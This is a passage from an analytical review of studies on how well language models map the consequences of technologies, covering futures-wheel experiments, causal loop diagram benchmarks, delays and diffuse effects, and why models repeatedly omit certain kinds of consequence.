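Allaham and Diakopoulos also used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated each list was. The coefficient is 0 when all categories are equally common and approaches 1 when a single category dominates. GPT-4 scored 0.55, the news reports 0.51 and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B 0.50, so GPT-4 was only slightly more concentrated than the news. It differed more in the topics it favoured, writing about economic harms two and a half times as often as the news did and about societal harms much less.

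News reports also leave out some harms. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) is a shorter paper based on the same experiment. It notes that alienation and loss of agency, two harms known from the research literature, were missing from the news reports and therefore also from the fine-tuned models' answers. Environmental harms were so uncommon in the news that they were classed as "miscellaneous". The shorter paper reuses the first paper's data and results, so the two count as one test.

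### Teams with a model at hand

In a more recent experiment, Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people in England in June and July 2025. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Half the teams had a tool beside their digital whiteboard that could suggest ideas, give hints and group notes. It used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

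The teams used different methods. Some filled in a futures wheel, while others used empathy mapping, in which they chose a person affected by the product and wrote down what that person would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams simply started with a blank canvas. All of them listed benefits, risks and mitigations, meaning measures against the risks:

| Product and condition | Benefits | Risks | Mitigations | Total |
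|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with AI | 68 | 96 | 78 | 242 |
| Chatbot, without AI | 29 | 80 | 54 | 163 |
| Kidney system, with AI | 33 | 46 | 59 | 138 |
| Kidney system, without AI | 27 | 42 | 29 | 98 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI wrote 48% more entries. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report an increase of 22%, but their own counts give 41%. These totals include mitigations, so they overstate how much the tool helped teams find consequences. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Three quarters of the additional entries for the kidney system were mitigations.

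Experts rated the chatbot risks from teams with AI as somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30) than those from teams without it, but no more novel. Ratings of the kidney risks barely differed, except that those from teams with AI were rated more specific to the product. With only two or three teams on each side, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference.

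Using a futures wheel doesn't automatically produce distant consequences. For the kidney system, the two teams that used a wheel, one with AI and one without, put only 6 of their 34 risks in the third ring, where distant consequences go. Raters found those risks much less plausible than the ones in the first ring (2.72 against 3.79). By contrast, the forestry workshop that Bengston and colleagues ran produced far more entries in the third ring than in the first.

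None of these counts measures what GPT-4.1 would leave out by itself, because people wrote most of the entries even in the teams with AI, and fewer than a quarter came directly from the model. Govers and colleagues observe that the risks people wrote were "more systemic and longitudinal", meaning wider in scale and longer in term, while those the AI wrote mostly concerned what the underlying model can do or get wrong. They give no counts for this, so it is best treated as an impression from people who had read all the entries.

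### Why the two 2026 papers seem to disagree

Fröhling and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with agents naming risks that were more systemic than those people named. Both papers tested a companion chatbot and used models from the GPT-4.1 family, so the product and model generation are unlikely to explain the difference.

Fröhling's prompt asked for systemic consequences, whereas the prompt behind the workshop tool's new-risk button asked GPT-4.1 for one "specific, actionable AI risk" in fewer than ten words. The example it gave was a system that misclassifies CVs from people with non-English names. It also told GPT-4.1 to act as an expert on recent AI developments, which probably encouraged answers about risks from the technology itself.

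The tasks also differed. The agents extended their own chains over three rounds, whereas the button for a new risk gave the model little more than the product description. Another button was for risks that followed from notes already on the board. The people who used a futures wheel worked through three rings. They were also told to write risks that a developer could act on, so they too had a reason to stay specific, but they could put wider effects in the outer rings.

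The human baselines also differed. Fröhling's participants each worked alone at a screen. In the workshops, four to seven people, all with at least a bachelor's degree and many with a background in computing, talked for 105 minutes. A group like that may well identify more systemic risks than an individual.

Finally, the judges used different standards. Hundreds of raters applied a written definition to the agents' risks, while the remark about the workshops comes from the researchers' own reading. The two results are therefore compatible. In each case the model wrote at roughly the scale its prompt requested, and neither paper shows that language models are naturally better or worse than people at systemic risks. Testing this would require giving teams and agents the same instructions and having the same raters judge both without knowing who wrote what.

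### The gaps that recur

The studies used different categories, so the comparison is rough:

| Kind of consequence | Six-agent futures wheel | GPT-4's stories | One harm per technology | Team workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | None in the final lists | Not among the 50 types | Hidden in "miscellaneous" | No count |
| Legal and regulatory | 23% of risks | Three of four legal types absent | Governance rare or absent | Frequent among the AI's risks, no count |
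| Economic | 6% of risks | Job loss common, other labour types rare | Far more common than in the news | No count |
| Physical injury | No separate count | Absent, even on request | No unsafe vehicles or drones from GPT-4 | No count |
| Systemic or long-term | More than from people | Not tested | Not tested | Less than from people, no count |

The other studies can neither support nor contradict the environmental gap, the clearest result from the six-agent pipeline. Neither the 119 Europeans' taxonomy nor the categories for the news harms included an environmental one. The workshop tool's prompts did mention the environment, as part of a risk category and as an example of a gap to hint at, but Govers and colleagues don't report how often environmental risks came up.

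The gaps in legal and economic consequences don't recur across studies. GPT-4 wrote little about legal rights or governance in 2024, but legal risks were the second largest group in the agents' lists and a noticeable part of what the workshop tool suggested. Economic consequences were rare in the agents' lists, but when GPT-4 had to name a single harm, it chose economic ones far more often than they appear in the news. A developer who read only one of these studies might add an unnecessary reminder about law or economics to a prompt.

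Physical injury is the best candidate for a gap that more than one study found. When GPT-4 wrote stories, it turned physical harm into anxiety, and for driverless cars it named lost jobs instead of crashes. But 7.8% of GPT-4's single harms fell under "physical and digital harms", compared with 5.3% in the news. That category mixes bodily injury with harms such as sexually explicit chatbots, so we can't tell from the figure how much injury GPT-4 mentioned. The findings are also not fully independent, since both tests used GPT-4 and Nicholas Diakopoulos co-wrote all four of the 2024 papers.

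A few familiar topics account for a large share of the impacts in every study that reports counts. Mental harm dominated GPT-4's well-being stories, and more than half of the printed chatbot risks from the six agents also mention mental health. Three categories made up 75% of GPT-4's single harms, but the three most common categories in the news made up 68%, so some of this concentration reflects what people already focus on. Measuring how much the model adds requires comparing its output with how often people mention each topic.

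It is unclear whether any of these gaps persists in the models of late 2026. The workshops used a newer model than the 2024 studies, but they don't replicate those studies, because Govers and colleagues didn't sort the AI's suggestions into the earlier categories. A proper replication would be simple. The test with single harms needs 514 short answers. The test with stories needs 100, but several hundred would be better, because a count of zero would then give an upper limit lower than 26%. Asking each model for twenty harms per technology instead of one would also show whether it ever lists crashes as a harm of driverless cars.

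## How well do models capture delayed, diffuse and cross-domain effects?

The gaps covered so far are missing topics, such as the environment or physical injury. A map could include every topic and still contain only effects that come quickly, fall on one obvious group and stay within one field. A researcher checking for that needs a reference that records how effects are connected. System dynamics, a method for modelling how systems change over time, has many such references. Its textbooks often print a short text next to an expert's diagram of the causes it describes, so a researcher can give a model the text and compare the model's diagram with the expert's. We can learn a fair amount about feedback from these experiments, but less about delays and only a little about diffuse and cross-domain effects.

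### Why a tree can't show feedback or delays

Suppose a company is short of cash and takes out a loan. The loan eases the shortage, but the company now owes interest and repayments. These make it short of cash again, so it borrows more. Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a story like this from a 1998 textbook. Modellers call the pattern "Fixes That Fail" and draw it as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect causes to effects. This one needs three variables and four arrows (the speeds are illustrative):

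| Cause | Effect | Sign | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cash | Borrowing | + | Fast |
| Borrowing | Need for cash | − | Fast |
| Borrowing | Interest and payments | + | Slow |
| Interest and payments | Need for cash | + | Slow |

A plus sign means the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means it moves in the opposite direction. A feedback loop is a path of arrows that returns to where it started. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, which means it counteracts the original change. Any other loop is reinforcing, which means it amplifies the change. The loan works at first because borrowing and the need for cash form a balancing loop, but it stops working because the path through interest forms a reinforcing one.

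In a futures wheel with "the company takes out a loan" at the centre, the first ring would contain "it has enough cash" and "it owes interest". The second ring would contain "it runs short of cash again", and the third "it takes out another loan". The second loan starts another round with more debt, but the wheel shows it as the end of a chain because branches only run outwards and can't return to the centre. An agent could fill in all three rings correctly and the reader still wouldn't see that the debt keeps growing.

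The rings don't show when effects will happen either. Third-ring effects arrive within a month if the loan is due in a week, but they may take a decade if it runs for ten years. Asking an agent for a third ring therefore doesn't specify that the effects should be delayed.

### How many links and loops models recover

In *From text to map*, Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) built a program around GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. The program extracts causal links from a text, checks their signs, and then prompts the model again to close any loops that the text implies. They ran it on 20 passages from textbooks and articles, the longest of which had 470 words. On average, it found 59% of the links and 66% of the loops in the diagrams that experts had drawn.

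Those averages give a diagram with 4 links as much weight as one with 23. If one adds up all 20 diagrams, the program found 130 of 245 links (53%) and 37 of 67 loops (55%). In the seven largest diagrams, which had at least 17 links each, it found 45% of the links. (Hosseinichimeh and colleagues write that the program found 70% or more of the links in half of the cases, but their table shows this for only 5 of the 20.)

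Most of the missing links, they note, were never stated in the passage, probably because its author thought them too obvious to mention. When a passage described every link, the program often produced a nearly perfect diagram. So the 59% depends less on how well GPT-4 Turbo reads than on how much the passages left unstated. But the unstated links are the important ones for a consequence map, because someone who asks what free buses will lead to has not put the answer in the prompt. The test doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo could have supplied those links, because the program was designed to extract links and cite the relevant line for each.

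A second experiment used answers from 30 people without training in system dynamics, who had written about a complex environmental and social problem. The program found 56% of the links that three modellers had identified in these answers. It also agreed with the modellers about feedback loops in 25 of the 30 answers. That figure overstates how well it detects loops, because the modellers had found loops in only five answers, and the program found none in three of those.

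Newer models have nearly mastered extracting causal links from text. For *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 tests with nonsense nouns, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. Each sentence had the form "the more of these there are, the fewer of those there are". Of the 11 models they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1 passed every test. GPT-4o found all the links but passed only 10 tests, because it got the sign wrong when a sentence described two things decreasing together. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation*, Liu and Keith (2025) similarly found that models with carefully written prompts could match expert diagrams for simple structures.

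These are easy texts, however. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of causal reasoning use synthetic or simplified passages that state the causes outright. A model can score perfectly on such passages and still be poor at finding causes that a text leaves unstated.

### Chains without loops

While developing their software, Schoenberg and colleagues noticed that models tended to draw long causal chains that never fed back into the rest of the system. A futures wheel has roughly this shape, but here it was a fault, so the team strengthened the prompt's instructions about feedback to make such chains less common.

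The models still tended to draw too few feedback loops when tested. Each model had to explain the American Revolution and road rage under various constraints. Six of the 18 tests per model required at least six or eight feedback loops, and the 11 models drew too few in at least 40 of their 66 attempts at these. On its high reasoning setting, o3-mini failed all six. Another six tests set a maximum of four loops, and the models exceeded it in only about 7 of 66 attempts.

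These models clearly produced chains more readily than loops, even when the prompt specified how many loops to draw. But drawing too few loops to satisfy the instruction doesn't show that they omitted a real one, because nobody has established that road rage has eight loops.

A later set of tests comes closer to measuring omissions. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, give a model a short background text about a real situation, such as a pandemic or an organisation going through change. Experts have decided in advance which variables and links any good diagram of it must contain. The model may add whatever it likes, but if a single required link is missing or has the wrong sign, it fails the test. These are the numbers of tests that seven models passed:

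| Model | Turning text into links (of 24) | Experts' required links, diagram (of 3) | Experts' required links, simulation model (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The models could turn almost any plain sentence into a link in a diagram, but they passed only 4 of 21 attempts to draw the mechanisms that experts considered essential. They passed 10 of 21 when they had to build a simulation model, and Metcalf and Schoenberg don't explain the difference. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the diagram tests on a wider range of models, including GPT-5.1 and several that people can run on their own computers. The best passed two of the three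 tests.

With three tests per model, a single lucky answer changes a score by 33 percentage points, so the table can't be used to rank the models. A diagram with nine of ten required links also fails just like an empty one, so 4 passes out of 21 doesn't mean the models found 19% of the required links. Still, most of the diagrams had a required element missing or wrong. The omission of links and loops has therefore been measured, at least in models up to early 2026.

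Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to describe the system in detail beforehand, including the feedback loops they suspect. The model then only has to organise what the user already knows, which it does well. This is good advice for saving time, but it doesn't help a modeller find loops they haven't thought of.

### Are the delays there?

None of the scores above measures delays separately. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues counted links and loops. Schoenberg and colleagues checked links, signs, variables and the number of loops. Metcalf and Schoenberg list reasoning about "feedback and delays" among the goals of their tests on required mechanisms, but they score only variables, links and signs.

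Such scoring can miss a link that skips a delay, as an example from the 2024 experiment shows. In a classic model of a growing company, customers wait longer for deliveries, so the company orders more production capacity, which arrives later. GPT-4 Turbo drew this path correctly but added a direct arrow from the delivery wait to the capacity, bypassing the order. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues call the arrow redundant, but it also skips the company's wait for the new capacity.

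The borrowing story is a better test because its point is a side effect that arrives late. Botello and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o with five prompts of increasing detail. All five diagrams contained every variable in the textbook's version, including interest and payments. So GPT-4o never left out the delayed effect, which isn't surprising because the story mentions it. But its diagrams didn't always show what the effect led to. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o found three of the four links. When the prompt told it to reason step by step about causes, it found one link and drew no loops, so in its diagram the debt had no effect on the company's need to borrow. Only the fullest prompt produced an exact match, and it practically gave GPT-4o the outline of the answer by including definitions and structures of the standard patterns.

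To compare loops, Botello and colleagues used this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{|R - R'|}{\max(R, 1)} + 1 - \frac{|B - B'|}{\max(B, 1)}\right)$$

Here $R$ and $B$ are the numbers of reinforcing and balancing loops in the textbook diagram, and $R'$ and $B'$ are the numbers in the model's diagram. The borrowing story has one of each. A diagram without loops scores 0, one with the right numbers scores 1, and one with many extra loops gets a negative score. But the formula only counts loops, so for that story any diagram with one reinforcing and one balancing loop would score 1, even if both loops were about something else, and whether the effects it shows took a day or thirty years. Botello and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends including delays when comparing such diagrams.

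The link score can also be too low when a diagram has the right logic but defines a variable differently from the textbook. With the fourth prompt, GPT-4o matched only one of the four links, although it got the loops right and a human reader gave the diagram full marks. It had written "cash availability" where the textbook had a need for cash, which reversed several signs without changing the logic.

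Metcalf and Schoenberg have one test that involves dates. They give a model a finished simulation, along with an analysis of which loops drive it and when, and ask the model to explain the simulation's behaviour. The seven models each passed three to five of the six tests. A model fails if it gets any required fact wrong, so the failures may have had nothing to do with timing. Because the dates are in the input, the test measures whether a model can read the timing of effects rather than predict it.

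The clearest case of a missing delay comes from a map of population change in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*, by Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues. The team started with a diagram that experts had developed over three sessions and a workshop, then asked GPT-4o for its own diagram, explicitly requesting delays. Some of the loops in GPT-4o's diagram did not close, and the team had to ask for corrections. They then merged the two diagrams and had ChatGPT revise the result using sources that included 28 journal articles.

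The map still lacked an essential delay. A baby born this year will not have children for about two decades, so a policy that raises the birth rate has a second round of effects a generation later. System dynamics experts recommended adding this delay when they reviewed the map, and the final version moves people through four age groups. GPT-4o had missed the delay despite the explicit request, and the people who drew the first diagram had apparently missed it too. This is one map, and it gives no reason to think that people would have done better than the model without the final review.

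In *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)*, Zeng, Voinov and colleagues (2026) avoid undated rings by giving each round of their system a time window. Agents that play experts in different fields analyse what will happen over a set period, such as five years, and the next round starts from their result. In a trial on the Dutch dispute over nitrogen pollution, the system produced two scenarios covering 2026 to 2041. These windows force agents to consider later years, but they leave out any effect that arrives after the last window ends. A child born in 2026 would be 15 in 2041, so the delay that was missing from the population map would fall outside both scenarios.

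These experiments only suggest that models omit delays, while their evidence that models omit feedback is stronger. Govers and colleagues' remark that people named longer-term risks than the AI did points the same way, but they gave no counts. A direct test would use expert diagrams in which some arrows are marked as delayed. The model would receive only a description of the change, and scorers would record separately whether it included each slow effect, whether it recognised the effect as slow, and whether its estimate was closer to months, years or decades. The diagrams would also need plenty of fast arrows, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling everything slow.

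### Diffuse effects: naming and specifying

Diffuse effects are easy to name. "Public health improves" would fit on almost any map of free buses, and "social cohesion weakens" on almost any map of a new technology. Specifying an effect requires stating who bears it, how it reaches them, and how large it is. The Fuzhou study of free public transport did all three for cleaner air.

Size matters especially for diffuse effects because they look negligible to any one person. Suppose free boarding saves three seconds at each of 20 stops. Each rider saves one minute, which is too little to change anyone's plans. But if 100,000 people ride each day, the daily total is almost 1,700 hours. A map that lists only "boarding is slightly faster" includes the effect, but its reader will probably ignore it.

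A simple recall score would give the same credit for naming an effect as for specifying it. This may overstate how well language models perform, since they rarely have trouble naming an effect, as the agents' general entries in the futures wheel experiment suggested.

Another textbook story that Botello and colleagues used, "Tragedy of the Commons", allows a rough check on diffuse effects. In it, people each take a little more from a shared resource until it runs out. Each person benefits from what they take, but everyone shares the loss, so the effect is almost purely diffuse. GPT-4o recognised the pattern with all five prompts and found at least three quarters of the variables each time. But it matched only 8% to 15% of the links, or one or two of what appear to be 13. The prompt with definitions and structures had produced a perfect diagram of the borrowing story, but here it matched no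 more than two links.

Wording probably explains part of the shortfall, as it did with "cash availability", so the human assessment is more reliable here. In that assessment, GPT-4o got full marks for the direction and sign of the links it drew, but the structure as a whole got one out of three, the lowest mark, with four of the five prompts and two with the fullest prompt. GPT-4o identified the problem and the factors involved, and each link made sense, but together the links did not explain how individual use exhausts the resource. These results come from a single story and a 2024 model.

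The population map shows a similar contrast. According to Izadbakhsh and colleagues, birth rates in GPT-4o's diagram follow much the same course across cultures, driven by modernisation and globalisation. The human experts linked birth rates to particular policies and social conditions. Both may be right, but a government that wants to predict its own policy's effects needs the kind of detail the experts gave, including which families the policy will affect.

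Some modellers expect this weakness to be general. In *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling*, Vanhee, Borit and colleagues (2025) warn that language models may under-represent minority perspectives and overlook differences in power. If so, models will be worst at identifying who bears an effect when those people are few or have little influence. But the warning came from discussions among researchers, not an experiment. The BEAMS project, which includes Metcalf and Schoenberg's tests, also aims to check whether tools can represent alternative perspectives, but had not implemented any such tests by May 2026.

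On this evidence, models do mention at least some diffuse effects. They plausibly fail to specify whom the effects reach, how they arise and how large they are, but little measurement supports this. A proper test would start from diffuse effects that researchers have already estimated, preferably in studies published after the model's training data ends. Graders would then score separately whether the model names each effect, identifies the people affected, traces the path to them and gives a rough size. Most evaluations report a single figure, which would hide the difference if a model scored, for example, 90% on names and 20% on sizes.

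Effects that become serious only at scale need a slightly different test. One paved driveway sends hardly any extra rainwater into a river, but thousands can contribute to a flood. A researcher could ask a model about a single driveway, then about a planning rule that allows them everywhere, and check whether flooding appears in the second answer. Similarly, one conversation with a companion chatbot uses very little electricity, so a researcher could check whether a model mentions electricity when the description specifies fifty million users.

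### Effects that cross into another field

The evidence on cross-domain effects is mixed. The strongest sign that models omit some of them is the lack of environmental risks in the futures wheel experiment. This lack was measured, but only in one field and with one set of prompts.

The population map seems to show the opposite. According to Izadbakhsh and colleagues, the experts' diagram covered fertility, families and the economy well, while GPT-4o contributed loops about education, urbanisation and modernisation. The link between education and birth rates crosses domains, and the experts had apparently left it out or treated it only briefly.

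However, GPT-4o's prompt included the team's initial hypothesis, which already named urbanisation and the education of women as causes of falling birth rates. So the model may have added the loops but not the idea that these fields were relevant. The result is a good reason to have a model work through a hypothesis again after the experts have finished, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o would have identified education as relevant without the hypothesis.

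To test whether a model can recognise a link that it doesn't produce unprompted, one could adapt a design from *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, which compares an expert map of the risk of power cuts with many maps by language models. In one version of the task, the model receives only a description of the system. In the other, it receives a set of variables to connect. A model with this gap might link power cuts to hospital deaths only when given "hospital deaths" as a variable. The study also repeats each prompt and records how often each link appears, which helps to distinguish blind spots from chance omissions.

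Safety engineers routinely list what could go wrong in a system before anyone builds it, and several of their methods could provide another kind of reference list for checking a model's answers. These methods differ in how well they cover the boundaries between components or organisations, where cross-domain effects often arise. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers consider how each part could fail. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design section by section and considers what would happen if, for example, there were more flow than intended, or none. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands and information that pass between parts, so it can find accidents in which every part works as designed.

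Suppose a transit agency saves money by moving its last bus from 11.40 to 11.10 at night, but the hospital's late shift ends at 11.30. Both timetables are reasonable and no bus breaks down, yet the nurses have no way home. A list of ways buses can fail would omit this problem. A model scored against that list could miss the stranded nurses and still have perfect recall.

A comparison between models and hazard analysts should use a method that covers the boundaries between components, and should score the hazards there separately. If experts listed 50 hazards inside components and 10 at the boundaries, a model that found 48 of the hazards inside components and 2 at the boundaries would have a recall of 83% overall but 20% at the boundaries. Reviewers who don't know which hazards came from the model would also have to judge any that the experts hadn't listed, because experts who know a city's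 buses well may never have seen the hospital's timetable.

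## Why do models leave out the same kinds of consequence again and again?

Models often leave out consequences they could easily have written. GPT-4 wrote ten stories about AI news and legal rights without mentioning copyright, then wrote about copyright when the prompt named it. Ignorance therefore explains only some of the omissions. The rest must come from how models choose among what they know, how later consequences in a chain depend on the first ones, and what happens to the entries after the model writes them.

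Consequence maps provide some evidence about prompts and filters. Most of the evidence for the other causes comes from studies in which people and models invented toys, metaphors or fitness products, so applying it to consequence maps is an inference.

### Typical answers come first

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed experiments in which people did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT and each submitted one idea. Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where two of the three researchers work, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of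 people who worked without ChatGPT were all unique. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Axios (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported similar repetition on a larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and compared them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

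That number makes the repetition look worse than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even if they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% mentioned a river. But people like that metaphor too, and nobody knows how often they would choose it. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

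Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, did have a human comparison, and sorted ideas by meaning instead of relying on embeddings. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. Every idea then received one category for its field, one for the need it served and one for the form of the product, from a total of 28:

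| Source of ideas | Categories used (of 28) | Different combinations | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea within a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o as famous fitness entrepreneurs | 27 | 164 | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 27 | 208 | 14.05 | 0.875 |

Without a persona, GPT-4o produced 990 ideas that left five categories empty. These gaps resemble blind spots on a consequence map, but the researchers derived the categories from the ideas themselves, so a few may exist only because some person thought of them. Within a session, GPT-4o moved on to new categories as fast as people did, but unlike people, it started each session in much the same place.

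First order consequences matter a great deal on a futures wheel because the outer rings grow from them. In the chatbot run that Fröhling and colleagues describe, each agent produced only about three.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this narrowness to preference tuning, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. People tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" meant that a base model, one without such tuning, considered the text more probable. For answers of equal quality, tuning then has this effect:

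$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before tuning and $\pi^*(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The weight $\alpha$ measures how strongly raters prefer typical text. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. $\beta$ sets how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Whenever $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so tuning makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

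Suppose a base model, asked to name one harm of driverless cars, answers "lost jobs" 60% of the time, "crashes" 30% and "more traffic" 10%. If $\gamma$ is 3, tuning changes these to about 89%, 11% and 0.4%, so "more traffic" drops from one answer in 10 to about one in 244.

But the rare answers are still in the model. When Zhang and colleagues prompted models to write several answers with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that on prompts where every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the correct distribution. For some prompts, the preferred option was ahead by more than 14 nats, which at a temperature of 1 means odds of over a million to one,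 so running such a prompt thirty times would produce the same answer every time.

These results don't directly explain what consequence maps leave out, for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues measured how typical the wording was, and a fluent sentence about electronic waste may be as typical as one about loneliness. Raters may also have preferred typical answers partly because they were clearer, which would be reasonable. Running the same futures wheel prompt on a base model and its tuned version would test the explanation directly. If both left out the environment, preference tuning could not be the main cause, and the training text or the prompt would be more likely. The 2024 experiment with news reports came close to this comparison, but its untuned models had also trained on the news.

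### Losses multiply along a chain

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of finding each step in a chain of three. It then has a 34.3% chance of reaching the third order consequence (0.7³). If three independent chains like this lead to the same consequence, the agent has a 72% chance of finding it through at least one of them (1 − (1 − 0.343)³).

Chains on a real map often share their first step. A transit agency that loses its fare income might cut night routes, cut suburban routes or stop hiring drivers, and each of these could leave more people out of work. If no agent writes that the agency loses income, all three chains disappear together. With $k$ chains that share a first step and separate afterwards, and a probability $p$ of finding each step, the chance of reaching the final consequence is

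$$p\left[1-(1-p^2)^k\right]$$

which can never exceed $p$, however many chains there are. For $p = 0.7$, the results are:

| Chains | All steps independent | First step shared | Shared first step always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 |

Models' preference for typical answers and their random losses along a chain of consequences make each other worse. Random losses alone don't produce a blind spot. An agent that finds a consequence in 34% of runs has only about a three in a million chance of missing it in all of 30 runs. But if the preference for typical answers leaves each of three steps with a 10% chance, the whole chain has a 0.1% chance, and all 30 runs would miss the consequence 97% of the time.

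This calculation is only arithmetic, and nobody has measured the probabilities on a consequence map. It also assumes that an agent has to go through every step. In the six-agent pipeline, each agent saw the product description again in every round, so it could have jumped to a remote consequence from an unrelated entry. One could test the explanation by adding a missing first order consequence to the map and letting the agents continue. If they still didn't reach the later effects, then the missing first step wasn't what held them back.

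### Six agents, one model

Adding agents helps if they miss different things. If each of six agents has a 20% chance of mentioning electronic waste and their omissions are independent, all six will miss it only 26% of the time. If they always miss the same things, all six will miss it 80% of the time, the same as one agent.

Six copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. Fröhling and colleagues gave theirs different attitudes to AI, which made the output more varied. The pessimistic agents wrote mostly risks, while the optimistic ones contributed more benefits. But calling an agent "alarmed" changes how it judges a product without pointing it to any new facts, such as what happens to a toy when its battery dies. The researchers also found that individual agents seldom repeated themselves but often overlapped with one another.

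Personas can do more than this. In the fitness experiment, the ordinary people whom GPT-4o imitated included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist. With these personas, GPT-4o produced as many combinations of categories as the human participants. Deng and colleagues describe a persona as "a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability". It adds no knowledge to the model, but prompts it to use knowledge that it would otherwise have left unused. A background guides the model more than an attitude does, although Fröhling and colleagues didn't compare the two on a consequence map. With the ordinary personas, however, each session explored less widely from its starting point (0.875 new categories per idea instead of 1.023).

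Different models may share omissions too. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) compared real survey answers about music with those of simulated respondents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all tended to exaggerate how many people like a genre, doing so for 10, 13 and 14 of 17 genres respectively. For gospel, DeepSeek's model was 62 percentage points too high and Anthropic's was 49 points too high. Averaging the three models' estimates would have done little to correct the error.

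Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. The lower end of that range is about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for answers with different ideas, so it is weak evidence that the models had the same ideas. A better test for consequence maps would compare six agents that run on one model with six agents that each run on a different model, and count how often all six agents in a group miss the same entry on a reference list of consequences.

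### What the prompt rules out

A prompt can exclude a consequence before the model considers it. Fröhling and colleagues gave their agents a definition of "systemic" that left out the environment and required a "significant impact" and the ability to spread "across the value chain", meaning from one company or user to the next. Diffuse effects fit this definition poorly. A 2% fall in air pollution looks insignificant to an agent that has to judge it in a single phrase, even if it is worth more than all the lost fares.

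This cause has the best support from tasks close to consequence mapping. GPT-4 wrote about several previously missing types of harm once the prompt named them, and in the two 2026 experiments the models wrote at roughly the scale their prompts requested. There is no controlled comparison in which only the definition changes.

The existing runs could provide a partial answer. Agents received the definition only in round three, so it can't have caused anything to be missing in rounds one and two. If electronic waste appears in the inner rings but not in the third, the definition probably caused the omission. If it never appears, the cause is something else, perhaps the model's tendency to give typical answers or the short product description.

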